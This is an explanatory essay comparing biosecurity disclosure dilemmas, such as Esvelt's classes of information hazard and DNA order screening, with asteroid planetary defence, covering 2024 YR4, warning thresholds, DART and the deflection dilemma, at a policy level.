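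Esvelt argued in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) that the experiment itself was physically harmless and that the trouble came from publicising the method. An information hazard is true information that can do harm if it spreads, and critics who warn about one may spread it further than the original paper would have. Koblentz observes in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice when the company that had paid for Evans's work later announced the synthesis of another relative of smallpox. The silence avoided drawing attention to the method, but it also suggested that scientists could now do such work without having to justify it.

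### Esvelt's three classes of threat

Esvelt thinks biologists are too quick to publish a danger in order to warn people about it. As long as they do, he argues, training them to recognise dangerous research will do more harm than good, because they will announce what they find. He prefers the practice he attributes to computer security, where nobody publicises a threat until a patch or other countermeasure is available. What a discoverer should do depends on the defences:

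| Class of threat | Esvelt's example | What the discoverer should do | Nearest case in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence already favoured | Gene drive | Publish once tests show that the defence works | A flaw that existing updates already repair |
| Repair possible but not ready | An agent that spreads more slowly than HIV | Keep quiet and help develop a countermeasure privately | An ordinary flaw awaiting a patch |
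| No repair in sight | An agent that spreads faster than anyone could distribute a countermeasure | Never disclose it, and look for a safer way to meet the same scientific need | A hardware flaw in machines that nobody can replace quickly |

A gene drive is an engineered genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild species. Esvelt, who proposed a version based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, told nobody about it until he was confident that defenders had the advantage. In the Hear This Idea interview, he says he was confident because a gene drive takes generations to spread, is easy to find by sequencing, and can be overwritten by a second drive. His team reported its first test only because the overwriting had worked.

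The second class is the closest to coordinated disclosure, but a vaccine would be much harder to develop in secret than a patch. A few engineers can write a patch, while a vaccine needs a factory, trial volunteers and a regulator's approval.

In the third class, Esvelt hopes that a safer alternative will discourage others from rediscovering the threat. But a single scientist has to decide that no repair is possible, without hearing criticism that might show otherwise. Esvelt would reduce this problem by having outside security experts review research plans before the work starts, when there is no secret to keep yet.

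Scientists who withhold findings also lose credit for them, and software researchers have found a partial answer. Anthropic publishes a hash for each flaw, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details are released, anyone can use it to check that the company had them when it published the hash. Szilard wanted journals to do the same for unprinted manuscripts. Hashes would suit the second class well, but a scientist who can never reveal a discovery would get no credit from one.

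### Why people are harder to patch

Esvelt's description of computer security is too simple. CERT/CC and Project Zero wait for a patch, but only until their deadline. They are then willing to publish an unrepaired flaw because that pressures the maker, and because users can meanwhile switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine. A virologist who finds a virus that human immunity cannot stop has no maker to pressure. Publication might push governments to pay for a vaccine, but most people could do little to protect themselves in the meantime.

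This difference strengthens the case for withholding. If nobody can make the repair, a disclosure deadline only determines when attackers get the information. Software researchers already allow more time when repairs are difficult. Intel and other chipmakers had about seven months to prepare before Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, became public in January 2018. Anthropic will negotiate longer disclosure periods for critical infrastructure.

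Vaccines also take far longer than software patches to go from design to widespread protection. A software company can offer a patch to every customer on the same day. Moderna had its COVID-19 vaccine design in January 2020, but half the world's people did not have a first dose of any vaccine until about November 2021. No 90-day disclosure window could cover that delay, and Omicron spread much faster than vaccination did.

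Nobody can withdraw a genetic sequence once it is published, and it stays dangerous until enough people are immune. Instructions for attacking a computer can't be withdrawn either, but they lose most of their value as owners install the patch. Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, is an imperfect example of this danger because countries already hold smallpox vaccine. Esvelt notes that 300 million doses are in storage, and he does not count smallpox among the viruses that could now cause an unstoppable pandemic.

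Companies that make DNA to order are the closest thing biology has to a central maker, because they can refuse to supply a dangerous sequence. A public list of forbidden sequences would itself be an information hazard, so Esvelt and colleagues have developed a cryptographic system that checks orders without revealing which sequences are forbidden. It could block access to a virus that only a few people knew was dangerous, but only if every supplier used it.

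### The case for openness

Sharing findings about a virus is clearly right once it is spreading among people. Chinese scientists shared the genome of the COVID-19 virus before most governments had taken the outbreak seriously, and laboratories around the world immediately began work on tests and vaccines. Keeping the genome secret would have protected nobody, since anyone could have got the virus from a patient. Esvelt's argument concerns viruses that have not reached people, where publication gives attackers something they don't already have.

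Even there, secrecy has drawbacks that its supporters can easily underestimate. Outsiders cannot object to research they have never heard of. The dispute over the H5N1 papers led the US government to write new rules on risky research, and more than three months of public argument probably taught officials more about the gaps in oversight than a confidential review would have. Secrecy also leaves mistakes uncorrected, as it did with the German measurement of carbon. A health agency that relied on a mistaken secret result could spend years preparing for the wrong virus.

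Withholding a finding may also gain little time. Two groups studied H5N1 independently and submitted their papers within months of each other. If rediscovery is that quick, withholding a finding protects people only when somebody uses the time to build defences.

Poorer countries have a particular reason to distrust restricted access. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO because companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. If the journals had published only partial papers in 2012, officials in Washington would have helped decide which scientists could read the rest, and countries where people were dying of the virus would have had to ask for permission. Those countries might reasonably have stopped sharing samples, as Indonesia had, which would have harmed surveillance everywhere.

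Since 2008 many laboratories have shared influenza sequences and related data through GISAID, a database that offers a compromise between open publication and secrecy. Users must identify themselves and agree to credit the scientists who supplied the data. These terms have made countries more willing to share, but GISAID has tens of thousands of registered users, so it could not keep a dangerous sequence secret.

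## Asteroid surveys, warning thresholds and deflection

Astronomers publish new asteroid positions online within hours, because knowing where an asteroid is doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Planetary defence, the effort to find asteroids that may hit the Earth and stop them, has therefore developed with almost no secrecy. Unlike pandemic policy, it also has a numerical level of danger at which officials have agreed in advance to issue a warning. In January 2025 an asteroid crossed that level for the first time since the rule was written.

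### Finding asteroids and predicting their paths

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in a night, and software picks out points that move against the stars. The observatory sends its measurements to the Minor Planet Center, which lists unconfirmed objects so that other observers can look for them. Analysts then calculate the elliptical orbit that best fits all the observations. According to NASA JPL's *Asteroid Watch*, the calculated orbit becomes much more accurate as observations accumulate.

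No measurement is exact, so many slightly different orbits fit the same data. Three centres, one in California and two in Italy, separately project these possible orbits into the future. The impact probability is the share of these orbits that hit the Earth, with better-fitting orbits counting for more.

Astronomers have found nearly all the largest near-Earth asteroids but fewer than half of those that could destroy a city. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 that are more than a kilometre across, or 95% of the estimated total, with about 50 still to find. It lists 11,373 that are over 140 metres, or 45% of the estimated total, with about 14,000 still to find. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020.

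NEO Surveyor, the telescope that should complete the survey, will look for the heat of asteroids too dark to reflect much light. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that a shortage of money delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The telescope will then need 10 to 12 years, so NASA will probably reach its 2020 target in the late 2030s. ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes and notes that the number discovered in 2026 is a few hundred behind the 2025 total.

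### Who sounds the alarm

Astronomers rate a possible impact on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do. Two or three new asteroids a year reach level 1, and nearly all of them soon drop back to 0. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and it merits public attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen.

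Two international bodies, both endorsed by the United Nations, act on the forecasts. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and space agencies, with NASA as coordinator. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs, brings together the agencies that might launch a deflection mission. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, gives their thresholds:

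| Body | Size of asteroid | Chance of impact | Time to impact | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN | Over 10 metres | Over 1% | No limit stated | Warn the UN and SMPAG |
| SMPAG | Over 50 metres | Over 1% | Under 50 years | Start planning possible missions |

SMPAG's thresholds are guidance, and neither body can order anyone to launch anything.

### 2024 YR4

On December 27, 2024, a survey telescope in Chile found an asteroid that had passed Earth two days earlier at a little over twice the Moon's distance. It was due to return on December 22, 2032. Early estimates put it at 40 to 90 metres across, similar in size to the object that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908.

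| Date | NASA's chance of impact in 2032 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | Torino level 1 |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% | A large telescope in Chile observed it |
| January 27 | 1% | Torino level 3 |
| January 29 | 1.3% | IAWN's first warning outside an exercise |
| February 18 | 3.1% | Peak |
| February 20 | Below 1% | New observations moved the likely path away from the Earth |
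| February 24 | 0.004% | IAWN's all-clear |

The other two centres peaked lower, at 2.8% and 2.3%, but all three agreed on the direction. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), by the NASA analyst who tracked the asteroid, estimates that objects of this size hit about once in 5,000 years. At that rate, the chance of another such impact before the end of 2032 was about 0.16%, so at its peak estimate this asteroid was about 20 times as likely to hit as all unknown objects of its size combined.

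The odds rose because better measurements narrowed the range of possible paths while the Earth was still within it. Suppose the asteroid could arrive anywhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long, and the Earth, 12,700 kilometres wide, sits on that line. The chance of a hit is 1%. If better measurements shorten the line to a third of its length and the Earth is still on it, the chance becomes 3%, although the asteroid has not changed course. As further measurements shorten the line, the chance keeps rising unless the Earth is no longer on it, which is what happened with 2024 YR4. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reports that observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the odds in a single day.

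SMPAG met on February 5, when the asteroid already satisfied all three of its criteria, and decided that mission planning was premature. The asteroid would stay visible until April or May, and waiting until then would use up three months out of nearly eight years. That was sensible, but waiting can sometimes use up the time needed for a deflection. *Pandemics and NEO Strikes* (Chapman, 2020) describes 2011 AG5, an asteroid that in 2012 had a 1-in-500 chance of hitting the Earth in 2040. It could do so only if it first passed through a small region of space, called a keyhole, in 2023. Deflecting it would have been fairly easy before the keyhole but very hard afterwards. Allowing time to build and fly two spacecraft, planners found that development had to begin in early 2013. NASA wanted to wait for better observations, which would be easy only from that autumn. In October 2012, astronomers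 obtained time on one of the world's largest telescopes and found that the asteroid would miss the keyhole.

Tracking 2024 YR4 also involved some luck. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a ten-metre asteroid on the same orbit would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February, while its odds of impact were still above 1%. Only the James Webb Space Telescope could then have determined whether it would hit.

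After the all-clear for Earth, the estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose to 4.3%, for the same geometric reason. Webb observed the asteroid again on February 18 and 26, 2026, and de Wit and colleagues now expect it to pass 22,900 ± 800 kilometres from the Moon's centre. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, estimates its diameter at about 61 metres and rules out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

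### Moving an asteroid

If the odds had kept rising, somebody would have had to deflect the asteroid. NASA tested deflection on September 26, 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a 151-metre moon of the asteroid Didymos, at about 22,500 kilometres an hour. Neither body threatened the Earth. Because Dimorphos is a moon, astronomers could measure the result from the ground by timing its orbit. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. The impact shortened the orbit, which had taken just under 12 hours, by about 33 minutes, partly because debris flying off the surface gave the moon an extra push.

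ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the asteroids Didymos and Dimorphos in November 2026. The ESA NEO Coordination Centre describes a stadium-sized crater spanning one side of Dimorphos, while other parts look unchanged since before the DART spacecraft hit it. Engineers need such details because the push from an impact depends on what the surface is made of.

A small push is enough if it comes early. A change in an asteroid's speed along its orbit shifts its later position by roughly:

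shift = 3 × change in speed × time

The factor of three arises because the push also changes how long each orbit takes. A push of one centimetre per second moves the asteroid about 9,500 kilometres, more than the Earth's radius, if applied ten years ahead, but only 950 kilometres if applied one year ahead. The later mission would therefore have to push ten times as hard to move it as far. No deflection mission is ready to launch. In February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported that humanity had no way to deflect an untracked asteroid, despite DART, in an article covering remarks on such asteroids by NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast. According to a study cited by Borzych, a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached 2024 YR4 in time to be useful, but nobody could have built one so quickly.

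### Lessons from COVID-19 for asteroids

People who compare asteroids with pandemics mostly want more funding for asteroid defence. Scientific American's *Why an Asteroid Strike Is like a Pandemic* likens the search for asteroids to mass testing for COVID-19 and calls deflection the "vaccine". It argues that both disasters are unlikely in any one year but almost inevitable eventually, and that small investments now could prevent either. In *How the coronavirus pandemic can help us prepare for an asteroid impact* (David, 2020), Lindley Johnson, then NASA's planetary defence officer, draws parallels in early detection and in advance preparation, which means stockpiling medical supplies for a pandemic and testing deflection methods for an asteroid. The former astronaut Thomas Jones sees the pandemic as a source of mistakes to avoid. Countries gave the WHO faulty data and then responded separately,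 and Jones fears that an equally fragmented response to an asteroid would use up the time available to deflect it.

All of these arguments apply lessons from COVID-19 to asteroids. They are reasonable for that purpose, but they can't show that a pandemic agency should copy planetary defence.

Asteroid deflection is also only loosely comparable to vaccination. One successful deflection protects everybody at once, whereas a vaccine protects the people who receive it, usually after a virus has begun to spread, and a vaccination campaign needs billions of doses. The closest medical equivalent to deflection is stopping an outbreak at the first farm or hospital.

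A repeat of the 1918 influenza is some 30 to 60 times as likely as an impact by a 140-metre asteroid, and would usually kill far more people. Scientific American criticizes the United States for spending more than $6.5 billion on pandemic preparedness over a decade and less than a tenth of that on asteroids, but on risk alone, even a tenth seems high for asteroids. A better argument for spending on asteroids is that a survey can be nearly finished, after which most of the benefit lasts for decades.

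### Alarms agreed in advance

Health officials could learn from the handling of the asteroid 2024 YR4. The UN's space office notified member states three days after the odds of impact passed 1%. Nobody had to decide whether the risk was serious enough to report, because governments had agreed on the threshold years before.

The WHO's main alarm depends on judgement. Under the IHR, its director-general may declare a "public health emergency of international concern", after advice from an expert committee, if an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries by spreading internationally, and may need a coordinated response. When the committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, it was split roughly evenly, and the director-general waited. He declared the emergency on January 30, a month after the first alert. At a doubling time of 3.8 days, infections would have grown about 240-fold in that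 month.

Many governments reacted more strongly on March 11, when the director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal force. The higher level of alert in the amended IHR, a "pandemic emergency", applies to an infectious disease that is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption. The disease must also require a faster and broader international response. The change gives governments a clearer signal once an outbreak is serious. Negotiators also considered a lower, earlier level of alert, which would have been closer to the Torino scale, but did not adopt it.

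The WHO once used a numerical trigger for disease, a six-phase influenza scale, with poor results. On June 11, 2009, it moved to the top phase because a new H1N1 virus was spreading in more than one region of the world. The definition of that phase was based on where the virus was spreading, not on how ill it made people. Some governments had vaccine contracts tied to the top phase, and when the virus turned out to be mild for most people, critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. The Torino scale for asteroids avoids this mistake by including damage as well as probability. Health officials would find it harder to include severity, because early estimates for a new disease are often badly wrong, whereas astronomers can roughly estimate an asteroid's size from its brightness on the first night.

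The consequences of an alarm matter at least as much as its wording. Crossing IAWN's threshold triggers messages and more observations, and crossing SMPAG's starts some planning. These steps take few resources, so astronomers can tolerate a rule that nearly always produces false alarms. If the forecasts are accurate, 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 1% probability of impact will miss. But a WHO declaration may lead other governments to ban travel from the affected country, which gives officials a reason to hesitate before making one. A lower level of alert might work if it released money for testing and started the planning of vaccine trials, without naming any country as dangerous to visit.

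Asteroid alarms can become too frequent even if each one takes little effort to handle. De Wit and colleagues note that a ten-metre asteroid hits about once a decade, usually without serious harm. If telescopes found every such object early enough, 100 alarms for each impact would mean ten a year, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) would probably have to raise its minimum size for warnings. For now, the minor alarms are useful practice. Astronomers who study asteroid composition and those who track asteroids by radar learned about 2024 YR4 too late for some of their best observations. Borzych describes how NASA tested an automatic alert the next time an asteroid reached Torino level 1, in April 2025.

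### Surveying the sky and the sewers

A sky survey looks for every object in its range, including ones nobody suspects, whereas disease surveillance mostly depends on sick people seeing a doctor. The closest equivalent is routine sequencing of wastewater, in which a laboratory reads fragments of genetic material from sewage, whatever organism they come from. Many wastewater programmes test only for known viruses. Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* proposes looking for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common, which would reveal a new virus even if it had not yet made anyone ill.

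How early sequencing detects a virus depends on how many fragments the laboratory reads. Suppose that when one person in 100 is infected, one fragment in ten million comes from the virus. A billion fragments would then include about 100 from the virus. When one person in 10,000 is infected, they would include about one, which is too few to notice. Reading ten times as many fragments would bring detection forward by 3.3 doublings, or nearly 13 days for early COVID-19. A larger sequencing budget could therefore give much earlier warning, without any government having to acknowledge an outbreak first.

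Searching archives is another asteroid practice that can be applied to pandemics. When astronomers find a worrying asteroid, they search old images for earlier sightings, called precoveries. In 2004 they estimated a nearly 3% chance that Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres across, would hit the Earth in 2029. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) recounts that images from three months before Apophis was discovered ended the alert within days. After polio paralysed a man in New York State in 2022, health officials similarly tested stored sewage samples and found that the virus had been circulating since the spring. Routinely freezing samples is a modest expense, and it would help investigators of a future outbreak work out when and where it began.

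Asteroid surveys produce longer-lasting results than wastewater surveillance. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid well, they can forecast its path for a century, but a clean sewage sample does not show whether a pathogen will appear the following month. Wastewater surveillance therefore cannot move toward completion as an asteroid survey can, and a government has to pay for it indefinitely.

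The proposed Global Virome Project would catalogue animal viruses much as NASA's survey catalogues asteroids, but the comparison is misleading for two reasons. Viruses evolve, so the catalogue would go out of date. It could also help someone use a virus as a weapon, whereas listing an asteroid does not help anyone aim it at Earth.

### Why outbreaks are harder

Public reaction does not change an asteroid's path, but a pandemic forecast changes how people behave and therefore the outcome. Even perfect data on today's infections would not let forecasters name a date and place eight years ahead. Better observation also takes longer to resolve the uncertainty in a pandemic. A few weeks of extra data brought the odds of an impact by 2024 YR4 close to zero while there were still years left to act, whereas a government facing an outbreak may learn how severe it is only after the best time to contain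 it has passed.

No country can hide an asteroid, because observers elsewhere can see it too. At least 63 observatories and other instruments contributed more than 500 observations of 2024 YR4, including some by amateurs. An outbreak, by contrast, happens in a particular country, where local officials control the hospitals and bear the consequences of announcing it. An asteroid warning could also do harm. NASA declined to publicise the strip of the Earth where 2024 YR4 might fall, which ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. When an amateur posted a fairly accurate map, a newspaper redrew it with extra countries. But the affected governments could not have suppressed the warning, so it did not depend on their honesty.

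The economist Scott Barrett uses asteroid defence as an example of a benefit that depends on the single best effort. If one country deflects the asteroid, every country is safe, even if the others do nothing. Controlling an outbreak depends much more on the weakest effort, since a virus that one country fails to contain can reach all the others. Developing a vaccine also depends on the single best effort, although getting it to people does not.

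In *Why a World State is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense*, Dufek argues that a loose network of states could not manage even asteroids. He thinks a defence system involving lasers or nuclear weapons needs common law and an authority with the power to enforce it, and he doubts that this authority could be democratic. The events of 2025 weaken his case on warning, because a voluntary network handled that task in two months. His argument is stronger for deflection. Nuclear explosives may be the only option for a large asteroid found late, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space. A push that falls short could also move the point of impact from one country to another. Most of the countries that 2024 YR4 might have hit cannot deflect an asteroid, so they would have had to trust those that can. Poorer countries were in a similar position in 2021, when they waited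 for vaccines from other countries.

### The deflection dilemma

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* that a technology able to push a dangerous asteroid away could also push a harmless one towards the Earth. They argued that misuse might become the greater danger because large impacts are so rare. They favoured surveying the sky but were wary of building a deflection system before anyone needed it.

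The warning has some force, because someone who wanted to misuse deflection technology would have many more asteroids to choose from than someone who needed it for defence. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a circle reaching out to it has some 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. For every asteroid that hits the Earth, a few thousand of the same size therefore pass closer than the Moon.

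There are good reasons to doubt that asteroid deflection would be used as a weapon. Steering an asteroid precisely into a target smaller than a country is harder than making it miss Earth, which a push in almost any direction can do. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by only a few millimetres per second. An attack would take years, astronomers would see the orbit change, and any state capable of it already has faster weapons.

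Pathogen research raises the same problem, and Esvelt argues against identifying pandemic viruses because of a similar ratio of possible misuse to natural danger. The replies that work for asteroids mostly fail for viruses, because a virus needs no steering once it is spreading, a small group could release one, and there would be no warning.

Sagan and Ostro could also separate finding asteroids, which is harmless, from moving them, which is dangerous. But showing that a virus could cause a pandemic may itself be the dangerous step, so virologists can't follow the astronomers' advice to search first and build defences later. They would do better to start with defences that work against unidentified viruses and don't help an attacker, such as respirators and cleaner indoor air.
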